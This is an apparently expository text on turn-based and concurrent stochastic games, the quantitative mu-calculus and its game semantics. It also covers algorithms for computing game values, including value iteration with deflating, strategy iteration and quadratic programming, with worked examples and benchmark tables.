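In both formulas, play returns to X after a state in B and to Y after any other state. With ν outside, each return to X restarts the Y loop with a new colour. If the run visits B infinitely often, only X's colour recurs forever and the payoff is 1. Otherwise one of Y's colours recurs forever and the payoff is 0, so the value is the probability of visiting B infinitely often. With μ outside, each return to Y restarts the X loop instead, and the payoff is 1 only if the run eventually stays in B forever. A run that keeps alternating between B and other states therefore has payoff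 0 instead of 1.

### The equivalence theorem

Both players may base their choices on the whole history of play. For a finite set of states, McIver and Morgan prove that three numbers are equal for every formula at every state:

- the value from the table;
- the smallest expected payoff to which Min can hold Max by committing to a strategy first;
- the largest expected payoff that Max can guarantee by committing first.

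McIver and Morgan also prove that each player has an optimal memoryless strategy. Everett proved in 1957 that games with a single least fixed point have a value, even when the players move at the same time. With simultaneous moves, however, a player may have only nearly optimal memoryless strategies. McIver and Morgan's theorem covers only turn-based games, but it allows any nesting of μ and ν.

The proof first fixes a strategy for each player, so that only chance remains. For a μ loop, it shortens the game to end with payoff 0 at the n-th return to the loop. The expected payoff of this shortened game is the n-th guess in the iteration from 0. As n grows, the shortened payoffs rise to the true ones, so by the monotone convergence theorem their expected values rise to the true expected payoff. For a ν loop, the shortened game pays 1 at the n-th return, and the payoffs fall to the true ones.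 So for fixed strategies, the formula's value equals the game's expected payoff.

We still need to find one memoryless strategy per player that preserves the formula's value. For Min in a μ loop this is easy. Let m be the least fixed point, and let Min always pick an option whose worth under m is smallest. Then m still solves the equations after we remove Min's other options, so the new least fixed point is at most m. It is also at least m, because removing options never helps Min.

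The same rule can fail for Max. In the game on s and t, both states are worth 0.3 under μ. At s, stopping gives Max 0.3 and going to t is also worth 0.3, so the two options tie. But if Max always goes to t, Min always returns to s, and Max gets 0.

Everett avoids this by comparing Max's options under slightly lower worths. For example, if the worths are 0.29 at s and 0.28 at t, one round of the calculation raises them to max(0.3, 0.28) = 0.3 and min(0.6, 0.29) = 0.29. Under these lower worths, stopping at s is strictly better than going to t, so Max stops. In general, Everett looks for a guess u, close to m, that one round strictly raises wherever u is positive. He finds such guesses by induction, fixing the worth of one state slightly below its true value and solving the smaller problem that remains.

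It remains to show that Max's best memoryless reply to u achieves at least u. By the easy case, Min has an optimal memoryless answer, and fixing it leaves a loop with only random choices. Let f be one round of this loop and m now its least fixed point. One round still strictly raises u wherever u is positive, because restricting Min can only raise the result.

Where m is 0, u must also be 0. A run that starts in such a state earns nothing and never reaches a state with positive worth. If u were positive at some of these states, one round from the state where u is largest would replace its worth with an average of u-values that are no larger, so the round could not raise that worth.

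Now let w = m + δ(m − u), with δ > 0 small enough that w is never negative. Because f is a weighted average plus a constant,

f(w) = f(m) + δ(f(m) − f(u)) ≤ m + δ(m − u) = w.

The iteration from 0 therefore stays below w, so m ≤ w and hence u ≤ m. Max's strategy achieves at least u. There are only finitely many memoryless strategies, so one of them achieves at least u for guesses u arbitrarily close to the original least fixed point, and it must achieve that value exactly.

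For ν loops the roles are reversed, and Min must avoid postponing forever. Once both strategies exist, Max's strategy guarantees at least the formula's value, and Min's holds Max to at most that value. Since Max can never guarantee more than the lowest bound Min can enforce, that guarantee and that bound both equal the formula's value.

### When to reserve the shares

McIver and Morgan illustrate the calculus with an investor who may reserve a fixed parcel of shares on the first day of any month. The shares arrive one month later, and the investor sells them at that day's price. The investor aims to maximise the expected sale price.

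The price v is a whole number of dollars from 0 to 10. Each month it rises by $1 with probability p and otherwise falls by $1, within its limits. The probability p also moves by 0.1 each month. It rises with probability 2/3 if the price is below $5, falls with probability 2/3 if the price is above $5, and goes either way with equal probability at $5. A cap on the price starts at $10 and falls by $1 with probability ½ each month. If the investor does not reserve, the market may bar a reservation in the next month, but never two months running. An investor who never reserves earns nothing, so the loop is a μ:

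μX·( {month}Sold ⊔ {month}(X ⊓ {month}X) ).

In the left branch of ⊔, the investor reserves, a month passes, and the payoff is the price. In the right branch, the investor waits a month, and the market then either allows a new decision or makes the investor wait another month.

If the cap never fell, the investor could wait until the price was at least $9 and p was 1, which would happen eventually with probability 1, and then collect $10. Because the cap falls, waiting may reduce the amount the investor can collect. A natural compromise is to wait until the rising price meets the falling cap and then reserve. The table compares this rule with the optimum, against the worst behaviour of the market, when p starts at 0.5 and the cap at $10.

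| Starting price | Optimal play | Wait until the price meets the cap | Reserve at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.16 | 3.68 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 4.88 | 4.17 | 3.00 |
| 5 | 5.52 | 4.17 | 5.00 |
| 6 | 6.00 | 4.16 | 6.00 |
| 8 | 8.00 | 5.61 | 8.00 |
| 10 | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

The investor should reserve at once if the price is $6 or more, and otherwise wait. In general, the investor should reserve exactly when the expected price in a month's time is at least the value of the whole game from the current state. The compromise rule costs the investor most in the upper middle of the range, where the investor waits for a cap that is still far above the price. McIver and Morgan computed the optimum by iterating from 0 in Mathematica, and Gethin Norman confirmed the results with transition data from PRISM. At that time PRISM could treat open choices as either all minimising or all maximising, but not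 both, so a separate MATLAB program alternated the two.

Changing the payoff can reverse the investor's best strategy. Suppose the investor's client only wants the shares to be worth at least $6 on delivery. Replacing "Sold" with a function that is 1 when v ≥ 6 and 0 otherwise gives the best guaranteed probability of this. The investor should now reserve at once when the price is $5 but wait when it is $6. Reserving at $6 gives a probability of only ½, because the price will be either $5 or $7.

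### Draws

Giving an endless run the value 0 or 1 suits goals that a run either meets or misses, but some games call for a value in between. McIver and Morgan (2006), in *A Novel Stochastic Game Via the Quantitative μ-calculus*, give the example of dividing twenty $1 coins. Min offers Max some of the coins, and Max accepts or asks for a new offer. If endless haggling pays Max nothing, Min never has to offer anything. If it pays Max all twenty coins, Min has to offer all twenty. If it counts as a draw, worth half the coins to Max, Min's best offer is ten.

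τₓ denotes a loop whose endless runs have payoff x. In the game on s and t, the value is x if x lies between 0.3 and 0.6, because neither player gains by stopping. It is 0.3 for smaller x, because Max stops, and 0.6 for larger x, because Min stops. So every solution of the equations is the game's value for some payoff on endless runs.

This loop adds nothing that μ and ν cannot already express. If Φ(X) is the body of the loop and contains no other fixed points, then τₓX·Φ(X) has the same value as

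νY·μZ·Φ( Z ⊔ (Y ⊓ x) ).

Each time play returns to the start of the loop, Max can either continue through Z or offer a draw, which Min can accept for a payoff of x or refuse by continuing through Y. Max wants to avoid continuing through Z forever, because the payoff is then 0. If Max keeps offering and Min keeps refusing, play continues through Y forever and the payoff is 1, which Min wants to avoid. Neither player can impose the draw alone, and if both would rather continue than stop, they settle for x. By the equivalence theorem, the new game has a value and optimal memoryless strategies.

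The investor needs such a loop when the payoff is profit, the sale price minus the price on the day of reservation. Never investing earns 0, which is neither the lowest nor the highest payoff because an investment can make or lose money. With the same starting p and cap as before, the best expected profit is $0.59 if the price starts at $0 and falls to $0.18 if it starts at $10.

### Goals for the whole run

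Many specifications, such as "every request eventually gets an answer", describe a whole run. Engineers often write them in linear temporal logic (LTL), whose formulas are true or false of a single run. LTL goals are *omega-regular*, meaning a finite automaton can recognise the infinite runs that meet them. De Alfaro and Majumdar (2001) showed how to turn any LTL goal into a quantitative mu-calculus formula whose value is the greatest probability with which Max can ensure the goal. Their result covers both turn-based and concurrent games.

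The translation is not a matter of copying the temporal operators. McIver and Morgan give an example with two states, A and B. From A, a fair coin decides whether the next state is A or B, and from B the run always returns to A. Someone who wants "eventually, the next state is B" might write

μX·( {k}atB ⊔ {k}X ),

where "atB" is 1 at B and 0 at A. The run visits B with probability 1, but the formula has value ½ at A. In its game, Max must decide before each step whether the next state will count. If Max stops at A, the next state is B only half the time. If Max goes on, the same decision comes up again later, with no better odds. Moving the choice after the step, as in μX·{k}(atB ⊔ X), raises the value to 1. The difference is the one between guessing a coin before and after the flip.

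Chatterjee and Henzinger's *A Survey of Stochastic ω-Regular Games* describes a standard form for omega-regular goals. A *parity* goal gives each state a whole number, its priority, and Max wins if the lowest priority that the run visits infinitely often is even. Any omega-regular goal becomes a parity goal if the game's state also records the state of an automaton that tracks the goal. Parity goals correspond to nested fixed points, with ν for even priorities, μ for odd ones, and the lowest priority outermost. In turn-based games with chance, both players can play optimally for parity goals without memory or randomisation.

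Other ways of stating the same goals do require memory. A robot that chooses between two rooms from a corridor, and must visit each infinitely often, has to keep switching between them. A rule that depends only on the corridor would always send it to the same room. A formula for this goal contains the corridor choice twice, once for when the robot is looking for the first room and once for when it is looking for the second room. A strategy for the formula game can treat these as different positions, so it needs no further memory.

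In concurrent games, the value of a round is the value of a matrix game. *Game Refinement Relations and Metrics* (2008) defines a quantitative mu-calculus for these games, with an operator Preᵢ(f) that gives the largest expected value of f that player i can guarantee in one step. It also defines a second semantics in which players cannot randomise. For one round of matching pennies, the operator for Max gives ½ with randomisation and 0 without it.

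Concurrent games still have a value for all omega-regular goals, but optimal strategies may not exist. In the earlier game with the hill and the snowball, Max's chance of getting home is n/(n + 1) with n rounds left, and the least fixed point of v = 1/(2 − v) is 1, but no strategy gets Max home with probability 1. If Max never runs, Min can wait forever. If Max runs with positive probability in some round, Min can throw in that round. Max can get home with probability as close to 1 as desired by running with a small enough probability in each round. Chatterjee and Henzinger note that for more complicated goals, even nearly optimal strategies may need infinite memory.

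### Infinite systems

The proof of the equivalence theorem relies on there being only finitely many memoryless strategies, so it does not extend to systems with infinitely many states. In such systems, an optimal strategy may not exist. For example, if Max can name any whole number n ≥ 1 and receive 1 − 1/n, the value is 1 but no choice achieves it. Mio (2012) notes in *On the Equivalence of Game and Denotational Semantics for the Probabilistic μ-Calculus* that even nearly optimal play can require unlimited memory. He nevertheless proves that the formula and the game have the same value on every infinite system. His proof adapts the *unfolding* method, which breaks a game with nested loops into simpler games and proceeds by induction on the nesting.

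When players can choose among infinitely many options, iteration from 0 may also fail to reach the least fixed point in the limit of the finite steps. Suppose Min names a whole number n, which leads to a state from which the run reaches the goal in n steps. Max is certain to win. But after any finite number of iterations, Min can still name a number whose state has worth 0, so Min's own state also has worth 0. In the limit, every numbered state has worth 1 but Min's state still has worth 0, and one more application of F raises it to 1. Mio's version of the Knaster–Tarski theorem therefore continues the iteration beyond all the finite steps. When players choose among finitely many options, the finite steps suffice for a single least fixed point, because the minimum of finitely many increasing sequences converges to the minimum of their limits.

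### Similar names, different logics

Fischer, Grädel and Kaiser (2008), in *Model Checking Games for the Quantitative μ-Calculus*, study a calculus with almost the same name but without chance. Its values run from 0 to infinity. Each step takes the largest or smallest value among the next states, not an average, and can multiply it by a discount factor, which may be greater than 1. Negation turns a value x into 1/x, and they prove that this is the only negation that preserves the usual dualities.

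They too prove that the value of every formula equals the value of a matching game, but memoryless strategies are no longer enough. Suppose Min can stay in a first state for any number of turns, each of which halves the final payoff. Max can then stay in a second state, where each turn doubles it. A player who stays forever loses. To cancel the halvings, Max must stay at least as long as Min did, but a memoryless Max either leaves at once or never leaves, and so cannot guarantee any positive payoff. Mio prefers the name "probabilistic mu-calculus" for the logic with averages, partly to avoid confusion between the two logics.

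Logics with probability thresholds also differ in that their formulas are either true or false. In pCTL, a temporal logic for probabilistic systems, a formula can state that a run reaches the goal "with probability at least 0.75", and this can serve as a condition inside a larger formula. Suppose a fair coin flip leads to one of two states, from which the probabilities of reaching the goal are 0.74 and 1. The overall probability of reaching the goal is 0.87, but the probability of arriving in a state that meets the threshold is only ½. A verifier needs thresholds to check that every state along the way offers a good chance of recovery, because a high average can include a bad state.

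No formula of qMμ can apply a threshold to the value of another formula. Each construction without a loop keeps the earlier error bound, so if two inputs differ by at most ε everywhere, the outputs do too. Loops also keep the bound, because it holds at every step of the iteration and therefore in the limit. A threshold at 0.75 would break this bound by turning 0.74 into 0 and 0.75 into 1. The bound does not cover errors in transition probabilities. For example, a state that leads only to itself reaches the goal with probability 0, but if it has even a one-in-a-million chance per step of moving to the goal, the probability is 1.

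Mio later added the ordinary product of two values, φ·ψ, and its counterpart φ + ψ − φ·ψ. In the game, these split play into two independent parts, and Max must win both parts for the product and at least one for the counterpart. The new operations do not preserve the error bound, and combined with fixed points they can produce thresholds. If φ has value f, then νX·(φ·X) is the greatest solution of x = f·x, which is 1 if f = 1 and 0 otherwise. The least solution of x = f + x − f·x is 1 if f is positive and 0 if f = 0. Mio and Alex Simpson (2013) went further and defined a calculus that can express all of pCTL. Pablo Castro, Cecilia Kilmurray and Nir Piterman (2015) instead built thresholds directly into a mu-calculus and gave it matching games, in which a player must meet a stated probability at certain points.

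Paolo Baldan, Barbara König and colleagues (2019) remove chance from the game. Their games apply to nested fixed-point equations over a wide class of ordered structures, including functions from states to numbers between 0 and 1. One player claims that a state is worth more than some number and must support this with claims about the next states that together imply it. The opponent then challenges one of those claims. For a fair coin, a claim of 0.4 could rest on claims of 0.8 for heads and 0 for tails, or of 0.4 for both. The claims replace the random draws, much as side payments did in the chance-free game for a single round.

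## Computing the value of a stochastic game

McIver and Morgan found the investor's best play by iterating from 0, and the same calculation works for every finite turn-based game. The results rise towards the value, but the calculation doesn't show how close they are, and on some small models they are still far away after a million rounds. Better algorithms exist, but nobody has proved that any of them is fast on every game. The problem is much easier with only one player.

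### What the second player costs

In an MDP where Max wants to reach a goal, linear programming can compute the greatest probability of reaching it from each state. The program has a non-negative unknown x_s for each state s, with x_s = 1 at the goal. For every action available at s, x_s must be at least the average of x over the next states. The smallest numbers that satisfy these constraints are the greatest probabilities, and minimising the sum of the x_s finds them in time polynomial in the size of the input. If Min is the only chooser, a similar program reverses the inequalities, maximises the sum, and fixes x_s = 0 wherever Min can avoid the goal forever.

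The linear programming trick fails when both players are present. At one of Max's states, x_s must be at least the worth of each of the two options, and a linear program can contain both inequalities. At one of Min's states, x_s only has to be at least the worth of one of them. If x_s = 0, this condition holds when the options are worth 1 and 0 and when they are worth 0 and 1, but it fails at the midpoint, where both are worth ½. The allowed points therefore don't form a convex set, so linear inequalities on the same unknowns can't describe them.

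Anne Condon's *The complexity of stochastic games* (1992) studies *simple stochastic games*, which are turn-based games where Max tries to reach a goal and Min tries to prevent it. Condon proved that the problem of deciding whether Max can win with probability greater than ½ is in both NP and coNP. This means that every "yes" answer and every "no" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time.

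For a "yes", the certificate is an optimal memoryless strategy for Max, a list with one action for each of Max's states. Fixing this strategy leaves an MDP in which only Min chooses, and linear programming finds the exact probability that Min can hold Max to. The answer is "yes" if that probability is greater than ½. For a "no", the certificate is an optimal memoryless strategy for Min, which leaves an MDP for Max. A strategy is easy to check but may be hard to find. With 100 states and two actions in each, Max has 2¹⁰⁰ memoryless strategies, or about 10³⁰.

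The problem is in both NP and coNP, so it is probably not one of the hardest in NP. If it were, the two classes would be equal, which most researchers doubt. Still, nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for it, and *Improved subexponential analysis of the Random-Action-Removal algorithm for 2-player turn-based games* (Zwick, 2026) still calls this a major open problem. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo, 2026) says the same of games without chance in which Max wants a high long-run average payment (a *mean payoff*) or a high discounted sum.

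More complicated goals don't make the problem harder in this sense. The nested fixed points of the previous section correspond to parity goals, and *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games* (2025) turns any turn-based game with a parity goal into one where Max has to reach a target state. If the original game has n states and its probabilities have denominators of at most M, the new game has size on the order of n⁵ log M. The conversion is polynomial, but a model with a thousand states could become too large for any solver.

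The table, drawn mostly from Zwick's overview, shows how the known bounds depend on the model. The numbers of states and actions belonging to one of the players are n and m. In a discounted game, each payment counts a fixed fraction less than the one before, which has the same effect as the game having a fixed chance of ending at every step.

| Model | Best known bound on the time |
|---|---|
| MDP | polynomial |
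| turn-based game with chance and a fixed discount factor | polynomial |
| parity game without chance | n^O(log n) |
| mean-payoff game without chance | polynomial in the size of the payments, but not in their number of digits |
| turn-based game with chance, in general | e^O(√(n ln(m/n))), on average over the algorithm's own coin flips |

### Value iteration from below

*Value iteration* finds a least fixed point by iterating from 0. It keeps a number L(s) for each state s, which is always 1 at the goal and starts at 0 elsewhere. After n rounds, L(s) is the highest probability with which Max can guarantee reaching the goal within n steps, so it never exceeds the value of the game at s.

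It is hard to know when to stop. In *Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games*, Kelmendi, Krämer and colleagues (2018) describe the usual practice at the time, which was to stop when a round changed the numbers by less than a threshold, and warn that the result can be arbitrarily wrong. Suppose each attempt by the machine from the previous section has a one in ten million chance of succeeding and the same chance of breaking the machine. It still succeeds eventually with probability ½. The first round raises L from 0 to 0.0000001, so a tool that stops when the change is below one in a million stops at once and reports 0.0000001. A tool that requires the *relative* change to be below one in a million stops at about 0.083.

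Discounted games don't have this problem. With a discount factor γ, each round changes the numbers by at most γ times the previous round's change. If the latest change was at most ε, all later changes add up to at most ε(γ + γ² + …) = εγ/(1 − γ), which is 99ε for γ = 0.99. The machine behaves like a game with γ = 1 − 2/10,000,000, for which the bound is about five million times ε. If a run can loop forever, no γ below 1 gives such a bound.

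Value iteration can also be very slow. Suppose the goal is to get 30 heads in a row with a fair coin. The probability is 1, because there is no limit on the number of flips, and the model needs only 31 states. But after a million rounds, L is only about 0.0005 at the start state, because a streak of 30 heads takes about two billion flips on average.

According to Kelmendi and colleagues, the only earlier way to get a guarantee from value iteration was to run it for K² iterations and round the result to the nearest multiple of 1/K. K depends on the game and grows exponentially with the number of states, so the method is impractical even for small games.

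### Value iteration from above

One remedy is to compute a second sequence, U, which starts from 1 everywhere except at states that have no path to the goal. The value always lies between L and U, so the calculation can stop when they are less than ε apart. This works for the machine, though slowly. In other games, U can converge to a limit above the value.

In an example from Kelmendi and colleagues, Max can try for the goal at state q, which wins with probability 1/3, loses with probability 1/3 and otherwise returns to q. Max can also move to a state p, which leads straight back to q. The value at q is ½, and the lower bound L rises towards it through 1/3, 4/9 and 13/27. But the upper bound U stays at 1. Trying for the goal gives an upper bound of only 2/3, but moving to p gives 1, because p takes its upper bound from q, which in turn takes its own from p.

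The states p and q form an *end component*, a set of states in which the players can together keep the run forever. Kelmendi and colleagues call an end component *bloated* if the best payoff Max can get by leaving it is smaller than the lowest payoff to which Min can hold Max by leaving it. They show that every number between these two payoffs then solves the equations for the worths, as happened between 0.3 and 0.6 in the earlier game on s and t. If a game has no bloated end components apart from the goal and the losing state, U converges to the value.

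In an MDP where Max chooses, the repair is to merge each end component into a single state. Max can move around inside it and leave by the best exit, so all its states have the same value. In a game, the states of an end component may have different values. Suppose Min chooses at p whether to move to q or r. From either state, Max can go back to p or leave, with a payoff of 0.4 from q and 0.6 from r. Min always moves to q, so p and q have value 0.4 and r has value 0.6. Merging the three states would give them all the value 0.6.

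One could merge only p and q, but that requires knowing which exit is worse for Max. Here the exits have known payoffs. In a larger game, their values must also be computed, and if those values are equal, we may never be able to tell from L and U which states to merge.

Kelmendi and colleagues therefore leave the graph alone and lower the upper bound instead, which they call *deflating*. Each round has four steps:

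1. Update L and U as usual.
2. Set aside every action of Min that looks worse for Min than the current worth of its state, judged by L.
3. Find the largest end components among the remaining actions.
4. In each of them, find Max's best exit, judged by U. Lower U to that number at every state where it is higher.

In the example, the first round gives L the values 0.4 at q, 0.6 at r and 0 at p. Both of Min's actions now lead to values above 0, so step 2 sets both aside and no end component remains. The second round raises L to 0.4 at p. Step 2 now sets aside only the move to r, where L is 0.6, which leaves the end component {p, q}. Max's best exit from it is worth 0.4, so U drops from 1 to 0.4 at both states. In the third round, U drops to 0.6 at r and equals L everywhere.

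Deflating is safe even if step 2 sets aside the wrong actions. Min can always respond by staying inside an end component, and Max gets nothing from a run that never leaves it. Max therefore can't get more than the value of the best exit, whichever end component the algorithm has picked. Setting aside the wrong actions can only leave U higher than necessary for a while.

U now converges to the value. Suppose its limit were too high somewhere, and consider the states where the excess is largest. If the bound at one of them depended on states with a smaller excess, the next round would reduce it. So these states depend only on one another and form an end component. But deflating makes their bounds depend on an exit, and so on states with a smaller excess, which is a contradiction.

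### What the guarantee costs in practice

Kelmendi and colleagues built the method into PRISM-games, the version of PRISM for stochastic games. They tested it on the tool's case studies that ask for the probability of reaching a goal, plus one further model. They also built a variant that simulates runs, lets each player pick the most promising action under the current bounds, and updates only the states that the run visits. On one of the four models, PRISM's preliminary checks already solved the problem. The others gave these times in seconds:

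| Model | States | Deflated components | PRISM-games | Both bounds | Simulation | States explored by simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mdsm, property 1 | 62,245 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 17 | 767 |
| mdsm, property 2 | 62,245 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 29 | 407 |
| cdmsn | 1,240 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1,212 |
| cloud, N = 5 | 8,842 | 4,421 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 1,302 |
| cloud, N = 6 | 34,954 | 17,477 | 6 | 59 | 4 | 570 |

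Kelmendi and colleagues conclude that either the overhead is negligible or simulation makes up for it. The overhead is negligible for mdsm and cdmsn, which have one component to deflate. On the larger cloud model, the guarantee makes the calculation about ten times slower. Deflating takes over 80% of the time on the cloud models because the algorithm repeatedly searches the graph for end components. Simulation was fastest there, after visiting fewer than 2% of the states, but slowest on mdsm, where it visited an even smaller share. A user can't tell in advance which method to choose. The sample is also small, and its largest model has only about 62,000 states.

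They also ran a larger set of tests on MDPs, where merging is possible too. Deflating and merging took similar time.

Křetínský, Ramneantu and colleagues (2020) found in *Comparison of Algorithms for Simple Stochastic Games* that PRISM-games 3.0 still offered only versions of value iteration without a guarantee for these games. They added value iteration with both bounds and the two other methods described below. They also adapted an MDP version of value iteration that solves the parts of the graph in order, starting with those that lead to no other part. Once a part is solved, it needs no further updates, because its successors already have their final values. They report significant speed-ups from these and other improvements.

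Later work tightened the bounds or extended them to other games. *Sound value iteration*, which came from MDPs, computes for each state the probability x of reaching the goal within k steps and the probability y that the run is still undecided after k steps. If u is the highest value of any state, then the state with that value satisfies u ≤ x + yu, so u is at most the largest x/(1 − y) over all undecided states. For the machine with the tiny probabilities, this bound is 0.0000001/0.0000002 = ½ after one round.

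If Max can circle forever, y may stay at 1, and the bound then gives no information. *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (2024) shows that ordinary deflating doesn't fix this. Many pairs of x and y produce the same upper bound, so it isn't obvious how to lower them when the bound is too high. The paper still extends the method to games with end components.

*Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (2025) gives the first sound stopping rule for concurrent games, again by deflating bloated end components. *Solving Stochastic Games Reliably* (Weininger, 2022) extends deflating to games where Max has several goals at once and wants to know the possible trade-offs between them. Weininger also warns that a guaranteed result is correct only if the model is correct, so he wants solvers to produce strategies that a person can inspect.

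### Strategy iteration

*Strategy iteration* improves a strategy for Max instead of a list of value estimates. It fixes a memoryless strategy, solves the resulting MDP for Min, and then switches Max to a better action wherever one exists under the computed values. It repeats these steps until no switch helps, at which point the strategy is optimal.

Suppose Max can stop at state u with a payoff of 0.5 or go on to w. At w, Min can stop with a payoff of 0.7 or go on to v, where Max takes either 0.2 or 0.9. Max starts with the strategy that stops at u and takes 0.2 at v. Min's best reply is to go on to v, so w has value 0.2, and Max's only improvement is to take 0.9 at v. Min's best reply is now to stop at w, which raises its value to 0.7, so Max improves again by going on at u. In the third round Max has no improvement left, so the value at u is 0.7. Going on at u became an improvement only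 after the change at v, because w was worth less than 0.5 while Max took 0.2 there.

The result is exact because there are only finitely many memoryless strategies and each round produces a better one. The coin example has no choices, so one round is enough, and solving 31 linear equations gives the probability 1. Value iteration would take billions of rounds to get close to this value.

Loops need care here too. Křetínský and colleagues search the graph backwards to find a starting strategy that always heads for the goal or for a state that can't reach it, because Max might otherwise begin by circling. An implementation should also switch only to strictly better actions, because switching on a tie can make Max circle forever, as in the earlier game on s and t.

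In Howard's strategy iteration, the best-known version, Max switches to the best action at every state at once. Strategy iteration usually takes few rounds, but Zwick recalls that Oliver Friedmann constructed parity games on which Howard's version takes exponentially many, and that John Fearnley did the same for MDPs.

The fastest known algorithm for games in general is a randomised form of strategy iteration, which Zwick calls *Random-Action-Removal*. It picks a random action that Max's current strategy doesn't use, deletes it, and solves the smaller game in the same way. If the deleted action would not improve the resulting strategy, that strategy is optimal for the full game. Otherwise the algorithm switches to the deleted action and starts again on the full game from the better strategy. If Max has n states with two actions each, the expected number of switches is at most e^(2√n). For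 n = 100 that is about 500 million, compared with about 10³⁰ strategies. Zwick proves a tighter bound when some states have more than two actions. All known algorithms that don't use randomness take exponential time in the worst case.

Asadi and colleagues study why strategy iteration works well in practice. In their model, an adversary designs the worst possible game, and then random noise changes each payment slightly. For games without chance, they prove that versions of strategy iteration take polynomial time on average over the noise. Other researchers claimed such a result for mean-payoff games in 2011 but had to retract it, and a partial result in 2024 covered only games in which every state has the same value.

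The result can't extend to stochastic games. Asadi and colleagues cite a 2023 proof that strategy iteration can take more than polynomial time on MDPs even after such noise is added. Linear programming solves MDPs in polynomial time, so the slowness comes from strategy iteration rather than from MDPs themselves. Another algorithm might still do well on noisy stochastic games.

### Quadratic programming

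The third method replaces the "or" at Min's states with a product. Suppose every state where a player moves has exactly two options, every chance state is a fair coin flip, and every run ends. Write x_s for the worth of s, and x_t and x_u for the worths of its two options. The constraints say that x_s is at least both options at Max's states, at most both at Min's states, and equal to their average at chance states. Subject to these, minimise the sum of

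(x_s − x_t)(x_s − x_u)

over all states where a player moves. The two factors always have the same sign, so no product is negative. A product is 0 only if x_s equals one of its options, which must then be the larger one at Max's states and the smaller one at Min's. The sum is therefore 0 exactly when every x_s is the true worth.

In the game on u, v and w, for example, the numbers 0.5 for u, 0.5 for w and 0.9 for v satisfy the constraints. But they can't be the true values, because the product at w is (0.5 − 0.7)(0.5 − 0.9) = 0.08 instead of 0. The true values, 0.7 for u, 0.7 for w and 0.9 for v, make all three products 0.

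Fast algorithms exist for minimising convex quadratic functions, but this one isn't convex. If x_s = 0 at one of Min's states, the product is 0 when the options are worth 1 and 0 or 0 and 1, but ¼ at the midpoint, where both are worth ½. Křetínský and colleagues point out that a convex version of polynomial size would yield a polynomial algorithm and so settle the open question.

The original quadratic programming method also required every run of the game to end. Any game can be modified to meet this requirement, but the modified game is larger and has a different value, so the solver must then recover the original value. Křetínský and colleagues found a version that needs no modification, although its quadratic program can be exponentially larger than the game. They note that researchers had largely ignored quadratic programming because they expected it to perform badly.

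### Games with little chance, and games that mix well

Some mean-payoff games are easier to solve because they have few chance states. The value of such a game over N rounds, divided by N, approaches the mean payoff as N grows. The mean payoff is one of finitely many candidates, one for each pair of memoryless strategies, so it can be identified once the error is small compared with the smallest gap between two candidates. In *Universal Complexity Bounds Based on Value Iteration and Application to Entropy Games*, Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2022) bound the number of rounds needed in terms of this gap. They re-prove a theorem of Boros and colleagues that, for any fixed number of chance states, the time is polynomial in the number of states and the size of the payments. The method helps only when there are few chance states, because the gap can shrink quickly as more are added.

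Value iteration can also fail to settle when payments alternate. Suppose a run alternates between two states, and Max receives 1 at each visit to the first. If the current worths are x₁ and x₂, one round replaces them with 1 + x₂ and x₁. Starting from 0, the difference between them alternates between 1 and 0 forever. *Damping* fixes this by averaging the old and new numbers in each round. With equal weights, the difference becomes ½ after one round and stays there, and an undamped round would then raise both numbers by exactly ½, which is the mean payoff.

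*Solving irreducible stochastic mean-payoff games and entropy games by relative Krasnoselskii-Mann iteration* (Akian, Gaubert and colleagues, 2023) shows that damping works well for games in which the run always ends up in the same group of states, whatever memoryless strategies the players use. The number of rounds then grows with log(1/ε), whereas earlier bounds grew with 1/ε. Improving the accuracy from 0.01 to 0.0001 doubles log(1/ε) but multiplies 1/ε by 100. The number of rounds also depends on a constant factor, which can grow exponentially with the number of states if some transitions are rare but is small when every state can lead directly to every other with a fair probability. The result also covers concurrent games, for which exact solutions are generally infeasible because the value can be the root of a polynomial of exponentially high degree.

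### Solving a large model from its parts

Many large models contain several copies of the same part. An algorithm can save work by solving one copy and reusing the result. That result has to be a function of the values at the part's exits rather than a single number, because the part's value depends on where its exits lead.

Suppose a room has two exits and Max has two strategies inside it. The first leads to exit 1 with probability 0.8 and to exit 2 with probability 0.1, and otherwise the run stays in the room forever and earns nothing. The second leads to exit 1 with probability 0.3 and to exit 2 with probability 0.7. If the exits are worth x₁ and x₂, the room is worth

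max( 0.8x₁ + 0.1x₂, 0.3x₁ + 0.7x₂ ).

Max should use the first strategy if the exits are worth 1 and 0.5, and the second if they are worth 0.5 and 1. The room is worth 0.85 in both cases. Each room becomes a single state with two actions, so a building with a hundred rooms of a thousand states each becomes an MDP with a hundred states. Kazuki Watanabe, Ichiro Hasuo and colleagues have developed this approach for MDPs, and for parity and mean-payoff games without chance. They use *string diagrams* to describe how the parts connect, with boxes for the parts and wires from the exits of one part to the entrances of another.

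One convex set of exit probabilities completely describes a room in an MDP, but a room with chance and both players needs a max-min representation, with one set for each of Max's memoryless strategies inside the room. If Max has 20 two-way choices in a room, there can be over a million sets, though many may be redundant.

Approximation is practical when the room has few exits. An error in the exit worths causes no larger an error in the room's worth, so solving the room for exit worths at intervals of 0.02 gives its worth for any other exit worths to within 0.01. With two exits, this means solving 51 × 51 = 2,601 ordinary games on the room alone. Ten exits would require about 10¹⁷, so the method suits games whose large parts have few connections between them.

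## Proving bounds for programs with both kinds of choice

A program with a single integer variable can have infinitely many states, so no algorithm that keeps a number for every state can handle it. A proof can cover all the states with one formula in the program's variables, such as 5(x + 1). A person or a tool proposes the formula, and if it passes a check of one round of the loop, it is an upper bound on the value. Lower bounds need further conditions.

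### Backward rules for a small language

Write wp(S, f) for the worth of each starting state when program S runs and f is the payoff at the end. The letters stand for "weakest pre-expectation". If large payoffs are good, the rules are:

| Program | Worth for payoff f |
|---|---|
| skip (do nothing) | f |
| x := e | f with e in place of x |
| S, then T | wp(S, wp(T, f)) |
| if G then S else T | wp(S, f) where G holds, wp(T, f) elsewhere |
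| S with probability p, otherwise T | p · wp(S, f) + (1 − p) · wp(T, f) |
| demon picks S or T | min( wp(S, f), wp(T, f) ) |
| angel picks S or T | max( wp(S, f), wp(T, f) ) |
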